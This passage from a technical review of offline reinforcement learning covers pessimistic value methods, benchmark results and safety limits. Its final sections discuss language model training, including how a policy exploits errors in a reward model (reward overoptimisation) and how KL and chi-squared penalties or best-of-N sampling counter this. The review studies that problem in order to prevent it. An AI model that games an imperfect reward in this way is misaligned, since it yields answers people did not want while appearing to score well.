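A negative c makes the rule pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and a c of zero makes it greedy. Each rule was judged by its worst-case shortfall over all possible sets of true rewards, with the number of records for each action held fixed. Every rule with c in a broad range around zero came within a logarithmic factor of the smallest worst-case shortfall any rule could achieve. That minimum is determined by the number of records for the least-recorded action, and adjusting the averages cannot make up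 for the missing data.

The rules can still perform very differently on the same problem. Suppose one action has 10,000 records averaging 0.3 and another has one record of 0.4. A strongly pessimistic rule picks the first action, and the other two rules pick the second. The pessimistic rule is right if the second action's true mean is 0.1, but wrong if it is 0.8. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule and any constant factor, there is a problem on which another rule with a good worst case does better by more than that factor.

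Two arguments for pessimism still hold despite this result. One is based on how often each approach has the better theoretical bound. Suppose that five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one each. The pessimistic rule then has a better bound than the optimistic rule in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. Optimism has the advantage only when the behaviour policy thoroughly tried the bad actions and neglected the good ones. People making real decisions usually try to do the reverse, although doctors who all followed a mistaken guideline would produce records that favour optimism.

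The other argument uses a different standard, the shortfall divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the records. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. Pessimism does well whenever the records contain good evidence about the best action, which is also when the guarantee by Jin and colleagues is useful. Choosing this standard is a judgement about which problems matter, and a rule that does well by it can still do badly when the records contain little evidence about the best action.

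### A cautious rule is not an accurate belief

A pessimistic value is used to choose actions, and it can be far from the reward an action would actually bring. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, a fully pessimistic agent gives withholding vasopressors the lowest possible score, 0% survival, when the true figure is 10% in world A and 60% in world B. The agent therefore gives the drug, with which 40% survive. This is the right choice in world A, but it lowers survival by 20 percentage points in world B.

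Avoiding an untried action may still be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues note that maximising a lower bound agrees with a standard economic model of people who dislike uncertainty. But this dislike is a preference about how to act when evidence is missing, and it doesn't show that the untried action is bad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high.

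Jin and colleagues obtain their penalty by reversing the sign of the bonus that optimistic exploration methods give to little-known actions. Given the same records, a little-known action would therefore score high for an agent that can experiment and low for one that cannot. The action is the same in both cases, so at least one of the scores must be a poor prediction.

A treatment may also get a low score, such as −50, either because many recorded patients died after receiving it or because nobody has ever received it. The greedy choice is the same in both cases, but a doctor who used the scores to judge danger would be misled in the second. Pessimistic value iteration keeps the estimate and the penalty separate at each step, so an analyst can inspect both. CQL trains them into a single network output and is designed to exaggerate the gap in scores between recorded and penalised actions,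 a property that Kumar and colleagues prove for large enough α.

If the agent later starts to act and learn, the hot stove effect can preserve the false belief. In this case, the agent's low initial estimate comes from the training method rather than bad luck.

### Attempts to penalise less

Much of the work since CQL tries to keep its protection against overestimates while reducing the underestimates it creates. In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) describe CQL's pessimism as unbounded. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, CQL's estimates and gradients became several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods after the same amount of training. Large gradients can destabilise the policy, and an agent that starts acting after offline training may need many updates to unlearn the pessimism.

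*Cal-QL* (2023) introduced calibrated Q-learning, which adds a floor by no longer pushing down an action's estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy. In the example with estimates of 2, 1 and 5, the reference could be the behaviour policy, which chooses the first two actions equally often and so has a value of 1.5. The third estimate would fall from 5 to about 1.5. It would no longer exceed the estimate for the best recorded action, but it would stay on the scale of real returns, and a few trials could correct it. The floor isn't evidence about the third action, so 1.5 would be a serious overestimate if that action were disastrous.

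Choi and Xu object that both methods favour recorded actions over all others, even when the episode ended in failure. Their own method, RankQ, trains the network to score an action from a successful episode highest, followed by a slightly altered version of it, a more heavily altered version, and finally a random action. Actions from failed episodes only have to score higher than random ones. RankQ needs episodes labelled as successes or failures, and it assumes that actions closer to a successful one are better. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this heuristic may be wrong for individual actions. They rely on the ordinary Q-learning error to correct mistakes, but it can directly correct only the scores of actions in the data.

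Relying less on the value estimates for the new policy's actions also reduces the pessimism needed. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine CQL's penalty with targets that use several steps of the recorded episode. The resulting estimates are for a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the new policy otherwise. A higher λ reduces extrapolation error, so a mild penalty is enough, but it also moves the estimates away from the values of the best policy.

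Selective methods try to identify which untried actions to penalize. The method in *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a proposed action is unusual. It adds noise to the action, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from recorded actions, to restore it. If the error exceeds a threshold based on the errors for recorded actions, the method treats the action as an outlier. A learned model of the environment then predicts the state that the outlier would lead to. The action gets a bonus if that state looks familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state reached by the best action that resembles the recorded ones. Otherwise, training pushes the outlier's estimated value towards the lowest possible return.

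This method could preserve good actions that CQL would suppress, but it moves the extrapolation from the value network to the model of the environment. That model is trained on the same records and has to predict the results of actions they don't contain. If every severely ill patient in the records received vasopressors, the model might predict that an untreated patient would move to an ordinary, stable state. The method would then reward withholding the drug equally in world A and world B.

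*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* penalises only actions that the agent could never perform, to counter the straight-line extrapolation described earlier. If a robot joint accepts commands between −1 and 1, the method trains the network to give the lowest possible value to commands 100 to 1,000 times beyond those limits. This bends the estimates downwards outside the data without directly penalising any action the robot can take. The method also multiplies the rewards by a large factor and uses layer normalisation, which together make the network treat actions outside the data as less similar to recorded ones.

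Even this lighter approach is meant to rank actions usefully more than accurately. In the paper's toy problem, the true value rises steadily with distance from the centre, and the data stop at a distance of 0.5. With larger rewards and normalisation, the estimates beyond that distance drop below those within it, which the paper presents as a success. The true values there are higher than any in the data, so an agent that follows the estimates would stay inside the recorded region and miss the best actions.

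## How well these methods work, and whether they make agents safer

An agent can choose well even if its value estimates are inaccurate, so researchers usually judge offline methods by how much reward the trained agent earns once it acts. Much of this testing uses D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets. On its scale, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

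### Early scores and hidden tests

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, retrained CQL and IQL on D4RL data and got scores close to those in the original papers. Four of their results show where the early gains came from:

| Data | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one partly trained policy | 44 | 53 | 57 | 85 |
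| Hopper, many policies | 15 | 27 | 61 | 80 |
| Two-legged walker, many policies | 15 | 19 | 58 | 74 |
| Two-legged walker, expert | 107 | 108 | 111 | 108 |

These methods improve on imitation most when the records come from many policies and so contain both good and bad choices. When the records come from experts, imitation already does well, so these methods add little.

Li and colleagues trained CQL agents at four penalty strengths for each dataset, ran them in the simulator and kept the strength that scored best. Their choice of strength therefore relied on feedback from the environment, which offline learning is supposed to do without.

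*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many papers tune their methods by testing policies in the environment, without counting the tests. Published scores therefore partly reflect how much tuning each method received. The researchers re-evaluated ten methods on nine datasets with a limited number of tests. For each method, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range its designers had used. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and can try one at a time, for one episode each. After each try, they recorded the true average score of the policy that looked best so far.

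No method did well on every dataset. IQL ranked first on four of the nine datasets for at least one number of tests, and ReBRAC, which maximises estimated value but penalises departures from the recorded actions, did so on five. Outside the locomotion tasks, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain imitation. Their designers had originally tested them only on locomotion. Jackson and colleagues also built a single program that combines the parts of most existing methods. They left CQL out because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

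More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On one hopping dataset, some policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. A user who tries each policy only once can easily pick one of these because of a lucky run.

### Wrong values or poor use of them

Most of the methods described so far try to improve the value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether poor estimates are the main reason offline agents perform badly. An agent could also fail because it turns good estimates into a poor policy, or because its policy works badly in states that the data do not cover. In 15,488 training runs across eight environments, the team combined different ways of learning values with different ways of deriving a policy from them, and varied the amount of data for each step separately.

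The method of deriving the policy from the learned values often mattered more than the method of learning those values. In one task, a simulated walker learned from highly varied exploratory data. It scored 99 with IQL's values and IQL's usual weighted imitation. Replacing IQL's value method with SARSA lowered the score to 94. Keeping IQL's values but training the policy to maximise them directly, with a penalty for straying from recorded actions, raised the score to 191. Direct maximisation matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method.

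Park and colleagues give several reasons. Weighted imitation can only produce actions between recorded ones, while direct maximisation can go somewhat beyond them. The exponential weights also let a few records dominate. For example, a record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so the policy may in effect learn from a small part of the data and overfit it. The main exception was a large maze with a reward only at the goal, where all three ways of deriving a policy scored 0 with SARSA's values and between 12 and 24 with IQL's.

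To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues took agents trained offline and measured how far their actions differed from an expert's as they practised in the environment. In many of the six tasks, practice reduced this error only in the states the agents themselves visited. The error stayed flat in recorded states and in held-out states from the same source. The researchers conclude that offline methods may already choose actions about as well as they can in familiar states. A flat error is only indirect evidence for this, since the method could have stopped improving there for some other reason. But the error in the agents' own states was the best predictor of performance, which supports the view that unfamiliar states were the main difficulty.

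*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) later reached a different conclusion about long tasks. The researchers generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four hard robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and removed test goals that might require the agent to handle unfamiliar situations. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks. All four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes, and using a network with 591 million parameters did not fix this.

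A simple test showed that part of the problem comes from bootstrapping, in which an agent learns its value estimates partly from its other estimates. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions evenly, so no action was untried. One version of the agent used ordinary one-step targets, and the other used targets that add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. With 4,096 states, a value has to pass through 4,096 successive estimates in the one-step version and only 64 in the other.

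The two findings are compatible, because the earlier study also found that value learning mattered most in its long maze task. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes deriving the policy as often decisive and value learning as a key bottleneck in long tasks.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes values from policy training. A network trained only to imitate the data proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is similar to BCQ without its adjustments. On 30 tasks in which a simulated robot must reach a given goal, the method raised the average success rate with IQL's values from 48% to 68%. Even ordinary Q-learning values worked well, because they were only used to rank actions that resembled recorded ones. Proposing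 more actions gives the agent more options, but also makes it more likely to pick one whose value is overestimated.

### The structure of pessimism

Strong pessimism might make the problem worse if unfamiliar states are a large part of it, and several researchers have argued for as little pessimism as possible. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than the amount.

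Their test task is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The network learned from four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then had to work from other positions. Because the task looks the same from every angle, equivalent states should have equal values. The researchers lowered the true values by varying amounts before the network copied them, either equally at all four positions or unequally. The table shows average test returns over 50 runs, where 1 is the best possible:

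| Largest reduction in any value | Equal pattern | Unequal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With the equal pattern, values could be wrong by ten times the maximum return without causing harm. A theorem in the paper proves this for infinitely wide networks, provided the lowered values still rank a best action first in every training state by a large enough margin. The theorem therefore does not cover pessimism that lowers the value of a good untried action below that of a mediocre recorded one.

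In ordinary offline learning, the pattern depends on which actions the data contain. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on records from a single shoulder position and added a penalty whenever the policy's output changed after a 90-degree rotation of the input. On data of mixed quality, the penalty raised the average test return from 0.34 to 0.96, while adding rotated copies of the data raised it to only 0.68. CQL gave similar results. The method needs a symmetry that the designers know in advance, and the researchers tested it only on this simple task. Problems like sepsis treatment have few obvious symmetries of this kind.

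### When a cautious agent begins to act

Training an agent to distrust untried actions too strongly can make it less successful. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of CQL's penalty in a task with a robot arm and two cubes. The agent strayed least often from the usual range of imitated actions at a strength of 2, but it succeeded most often at 10. Above 10, success fell and the agent stayed no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty makes the agent's value estimates so similar that it can no longer tell good actions from bad ones, even among actions that the data support well.

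Agents trained with these methods can get worse when they start to learn from their own actions. In *SMAC*, De Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained agents offline with several methods, including CQL, its calibrated version and IQL, then switched to SAC, a standard online algorithm with no pessimistic penalty. In several tasks, performance dropped sharply at the switch and recovered later. Without the penalty, an agent moves towards actions that the data cover poorly, and errors in its value estimates change the policy before new experience can correct them. A factory robot could damage equipment before its performance recovers.

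More data did not prevent the drop in performance. In two environments, researchers generated larger and larger datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the data were sufficient for learning an optimal policy offline, online training quickly undid what the agent had learned.

To look for a cause of the drop in performance, the researchers tested agents whose network weights lay on the straight line between the weights before and after online training. In the two tasks where the older methods' performance had dropped after the switch to online training, it also fell and then rose along this line. In a hopping task, performance rose steadily along the line for three of the four methods, and the same three made the switch without a drop. These results fit the idea that a region of bad policies separates the offline solution from the online one, although training need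 not follow a straight line.

Their own method, SMAC, trains the values to slope upwards towards actions that were common in successful records, instead of lowering the values of all other actions. It avoided the drop in all six tasks they tested. In four of them, its total shortfall from the best policy during online training was 34 to 58% smaller than the best alternative's.

Keeping the penalty during online learning is another option. Choi and Xu found that agents trained with CQL, Cal-QL or RankQ failed in a large maze if they switched to plain SAC, but had some success if they kept their original training objective. Favouring recorded actions can hurt performance when most of them come from failed attempts, as in two of Choi and Xu's robot tasks, where the starting policy succeeded only about 20% of the time. In three simulated tasks with little data, including these two, RankQ's average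 success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

All these results measure whether an agent earns the reward it was trained to earn. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when that reward is wrong. They replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods and scored them by the true reward. One of the methods, ATAC, is provably pessimistic.

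| Data and method | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one partly trained policy, ATAC | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies, ATAC | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, one partly trained policy, ATAC | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Two-legged walker, one partly trained policy, CQL | 68 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

In the first row, agents trained with useless or reversed rewards did better than agents trained with the correct rewards. The agents with useless or reversed rewards also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, while the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. An agent learning online from reversed rewards would get more reward by falling over or hopping backwards.

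Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct, in which pessimism about untried actions makes the agent try to stay within the data for as long as possible. ATAC's settings show how this can outweigh the reward. If the worst reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that stays within the data forever and always gets the worst reward has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. ATAC allows value targets as low as −200, so leaving the data can look twice as bad.

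Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Data have this bias if any policy that stays within them and does as well as possible by the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true one. The hopping data have it because an episode ends when the robot falls, so most long runs are good. In the half-cheetah task, falling does not end an episode and every run lasts 1,000 steps. Agents with wrong rewards did no better than imitation on that task. Data from many policies also weakened the effect, because they offered more ways to stay within the data, including poor ones. Following Park and colleagues' 2024 advice to collect data that cover as many situations as possible can therefore make the agent depend more on a correct reward.

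The researchers helped create the bias in some cases. They deleted the steps in which a robot falls, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. In 15 tasks with a robot arm, they changed the environment so that episodes ended at success, and they note that the original version would generally have lacked a positive bias. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and each wrong reward by testing agents against the true reward. The true reward therefore influenced which agents appear in the results, although no agent trained on it.

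Another of their experiments suggests that CQL's collapse in the last row has a cause other than sensitivity to wrong rewards. When the rewards were correct and only the falls were deleted from the same data, CQL scored 2, while ATAC's score hardly changed.

### From staying near the data to staying safe

Li and colleagues conclude from their theory that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely enter an unsafe state if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. This could be valuable where collecting examples of harm would be unethical, as in medicine.

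They tested the idea on 16 simulated tasks in which a robot has to avoid hazards. They deleted every step that carried a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. Its agents met the benchmark's safety limit, a total cost of about 34 per episode, in nine of the 16 tasks, counting one exactly at the limit. Taking the best specialised safety method for each task gave safe agents in seven. But even though ATAC's training data contained no costs, its lowest result was about 17, and in one driving task it reached about 204. The theory assumes enough data and enough pessimism, and in practice the agents evidently left the safe region often.

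The inference also depends on someone knowing which records to delete. Falls and collisions are easy to label, but a harmful habit shared by all the doctors in the sepsis records would look like normal treatment, and a pessimistic agent would tend to preserve it. Li and colleagues make the same point about social prejudice in data. They add that changing the rewards may not remove the prejudice, because the property that protects an agent from a wrong reward can also make it ignore a corrected one.

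These methods can also fail in new situations. The guarantee assumes that actions have the same effects as when the data were collected. A car that learned from careful drivers on dry roads may keep to familiar speeds and steering angles on ice, and crash. If its state description includes the ice, every action there is untried, and pessimism gives no reason to prefer braking gently to braking hard. The results on unfamiliar states suggest that this problem is common even when the environment doesn't change. When Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on expert records from one shoulder position, with no rotation penalty, it earned only about half the possible return from other positions.

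An agent that stays near its data can also fail to intervene when it should. Suppose an agent learns to run a chemical plant from records in which operators kept the process going through every disturbance, so it has no data on shutting the plant down. During a rare overheating, the true value of shutting down might be −10, because a day's production is lost, and the true value of carrying on −500. The records contain only disturbances that passed, so the agent may value carrying on at −5. A pessimistic method would value shutting down far below −5, and the agent would keep the plant running. The designers could add examples of shutdowns to the data, but they would have to foresee which emergencies require one.

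## Language models and the answers they never sample

The plant operators never shut the process down, so their records contain no information about shutdowns. The problem is larger for language models, because a question has a vast number of possible answers and training can score only a few of them.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy is the language model. Treating a whole answer as a single action is often simpler, and makes the problem a contextual bandit.

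A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in theory overlap always holds. But if each of an answer's 100 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer comes up only about once in 38,000 samples, which leaves it effectively untried in most training runs.

If training rewards answers that a language model has sampled, an answer it never samples provides no learning signal of its own, much as a greedy learner gets no evidence about an action it has given up. If training instead relies on a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, the network must score answers unlike any that people rated. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers that the network overrates, as in offline learning.

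### How many samples a rare answer needs

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives an answer with a small probability p, you need about 0.69/p samples for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3/p for a 95% chance. For the answer that comes up once in 38,000 samples, that means about 26,000 and 113,000 samples.

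Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt scores +0.875 and becomes more likely, while the others score −0.125 and become less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

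The chance of success before reinforcement learning starts therefore matters. A 2025 paper by Fan Chen and others calls this the coverage principle. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle: pre-training on ordinary text helps later training mainly by giving good answers a non-negligible probability.

### Planting and removing an answer

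Clay and colleagues tested the principle by changing how likely an answer was at the start. They chose a film quotation about a box of chocolates and four open models from the Qwen family. They planted the quotation in one copy of each model by fine-tuning it on examples that contained the line 20% of the time, and trained another copy to avoid it. They then rewarded each copy only for producing the exact line. The table shows how often the models produced it before and after this training, in 10,000 samples:

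| Model | Planted | Unmodified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The largest model learned nothing without planting, because it never produced the line. The paper's text calls the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B a complete failure, but its rise from 0.48% to 10% suggests that learning had begun. (A count of zero in 10,000 samples is also compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.03%.)

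When Clay and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit for getting closer to the line, measured by the number of edits still needed, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained a model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a reward for the correct answer only, and 92.2% after training with credit for intermediate steps. Each step is easier to find by chance than a complete solution, so partial credit lets the model start learning much earlier.

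They conclude that a dense and accurate enough reward can teach behaviour to which the original model gives almost no probability. The maths result supports a weaker claim, since the unmodified model already found the answer about once in 25 attempts. The copy trained to avoid the answer never produced it in testing, even after training with partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6. The starting probability does not explain everything either, because Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate, 3.5%, and learned the quotation almost perfectly without partial credit.

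### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how much coverage is enough in a small artificial world. In their text game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases, however, the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After two failures with the key, the probability that the chest needs the hammer is

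0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%.

On the last attempt, switching is the better choice whenever this probability exceeds 44%.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, which let them control how often the models saw a player switch from the key to the hammer in time, and then applied GRPO. When players switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When players switched in one of every 232 decisions or less often, none of the 90 runs did. In these models, GRPO reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

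The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. If qᵢ is the original model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem i, and each group has N attempts, the expected number is

D = Σ [ 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N ],

where the sum covers every group in the run. About one run in ten learned to switch when D was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

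The formula explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers 400 problems, of which only about 20 need the hammer. D therefore can't be much above 20, however often the model tries the hammer on those problems. The model learned to switch in only one of 10 such runs. Groups of four spread the same attempts over 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of which need the hammer, and the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs. When the researchers showed the model the 400 problems eight times each, it learned in all 10 runs, because each repetition gave it a new group of attempts.

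The formula also suggested that the switch seen once in 232 decisions only needed more training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with the formula's 15.1. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues probably included those 20 runs when they fitted the formula, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. They then changed the training method or model size in twelve ways. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But the number of groups needed changed by a factor of two to three with a lower learning rate, and a formula fitted to the other settings failed to predict the results for new model sizes. The figure of 35 is therefore unlikely to apply to large commercial models.

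Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine obstacle types tested or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one type during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general rule from obstacles where it did switch and succeed, which was to try the other tool after the usual one fails. An action's probability can therefore change a great deal even if the model never samples that action, but the change depends on what the model learns from other situations.

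### Making the model explore

Ordinary training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. A standard measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it below the original model's for large k. The trained model gave correct answers more often on problems it could already solve, but lost some rare solutions to harder ones.

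Their remedy adds a bonus for unusual answers to the reward. For each answer they average the network's internal activations into a list of numbers, h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where the matrix Σ summarises the other answers in the group along with this one. The bonus is large if h points in a direction that few of the answers share. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, a model trained with this bonus was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as the GRPO model was in 256. On another maths test, its answers were also less likely under the original model than GRPO's were, which suggests that it had moved beyond the original model's habits.

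A novelty bonus helps only if the model can distinguish new approaches from nonsense. Tuyls and colleagues also used the method without any training, to choose a varied set from a large pool of answers. With strong models, finding a correct answer almost always took fewer checks, but the weakest models gained nothing or got worse. The method also failed to help when they generated the pool with very random sampling, which produces incoherent answers that look novel.

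Another approach protects rare tokens during training. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO suppresses the occasional use of words like "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness made irrelevant words more common too, and performance collapsed even sooner. Their method ignores tokens less than 2% as probable as the most likely one, and limits how much a failed attempt can lower the probability of other rare tokens. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps.

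All these methods learn only from answers the model eventually samples, and their tests used tasks with a reliable check for correctness. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without such a check, when novel answers are the ones a reward model is most likely to misjudge.

### When the reward is itself an estimate

Developers began to train language models with reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Because no program can check whether an answer is helpful, people compared pairs of answers and a reward model learned from their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

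exp r(a) / ( exp r(a) + exp r(b) ),

where r is the reward to estimate. Researchers soon noticed that answers could get worse while their estimated reward kept rising, a problem called reward overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published a well-known study of it in 2023.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish this from ordinary overfitting and trace it to answers that the comparisons don't cover.

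The usual safeguard is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref that it started as. Training maximises the average, over the trained model's own answers, of

estimated reward − β log( π / π_ref ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, the penalty grows very slowly. Suppose the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model would give once in a million times. The logarithm is 13.8, so with β at 0.05, a common setting, the penalty is 0.69. If the reward model overrates this answer by 1, the model gains more than it loses by giving it every time. In general, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by a number proportional to exp(estimated reward / β). A difference of 1 in estimated reward then makes one answer about 485 million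 times as likely relative to another as it was before.

### A penalty that grows with the ratio

The alternative is a chi-squared penalty, which uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Let

C = the average of π / π_ref over the trained model's answers.

In the example, C is a million and the penalty is βC = 50,000, far more than any plausible error in the reward.

C also has a direct connection to the reward model's errors. Let e be the size of the error for a given answer. Its average under the trained policy equals the average of (π / π_ref) × e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

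√( C × mean squared error under the reference policy ).

If C is small, a reward model that is accurate on the reference model's answers is therefore also accurate, on average, on the trained model's answers. C equals D + 1, where D is the quantity that conservative Q-learning in effect penalises, so both methods apply the same form of pessimism.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The comparisons happen to include neither B nor C, and the reward model wrongly gives C the reward that belongs to B. With β at 0.1, the two kinds of training give the following probabilities:

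| Answer | Reference model | Estimated reward | True reward | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| B | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 1 | 0 | 94% | 26% |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2% |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.30. Training with only the KL penalty lowers it to 0.03, while adding the chi-squared penalty raises it to 0.36. With only a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.5), the average is about 0.34, but the model still gives about a fifth of its probability to answers with an estimated reward of zero. As the number of comparisons grows and answers B and C become proportionally rarer, the policy with both penalties approaches the value of always giving A much faster than any policy with a KL penalty alone.

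Neither policy finds B, the best answer. Like the guarantee by Jin and colleagues, the guarantee for the chi-squared method measures it only against policies that the data cover well, and the data contain no comparisons that include B.

Their practical method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It replaces DPO's log(π / π_ref) with π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref). They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, and another language model compared its summaries with a baseline. With β at 0.05 and one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β at 0.005, a much weaker penalty, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The new method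 is clearly harder to overtrain in this test, which covers only one task and one small model.

### Picking the best of many answers

Overoptimisation can occur without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model generates N answers and a program returns the one with the highest estimated reward. A larger N brings more good answers but also more overrated ones, as it did when the robot agents of Lin and colleagues chose among proposed actions.

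Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and let C now measure how well the reference model covers some better policy. When N is large enough compared with C, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most about

C / N + √N × ε,

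leaving out constants and logarithms. With C at 10 and ε at 0.001, this gives:

| Number of answers | C / N | √N × ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The second term grows because a reward model with a small average error can still have large errors on rare answers. If the model is wrong by 0.1 on one answer in 10,000 and right on all the others, its mean squared error, the ε² in this example, is 0.1² / 10,000 = 0.000001. But a set of 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of including that answer, and the program picks it if its estimated reward is the highest.

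Coverage also limits every other method that samples from the reference model and scores the results. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case any such method falls short by at least a quarter of √C × ε. Their own method applies the chi-squared penalty during sampling and comes within a constant factor of this bound. It accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far the answer's estimated reward exceeds a threshold, so it doesn't always return the top one. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

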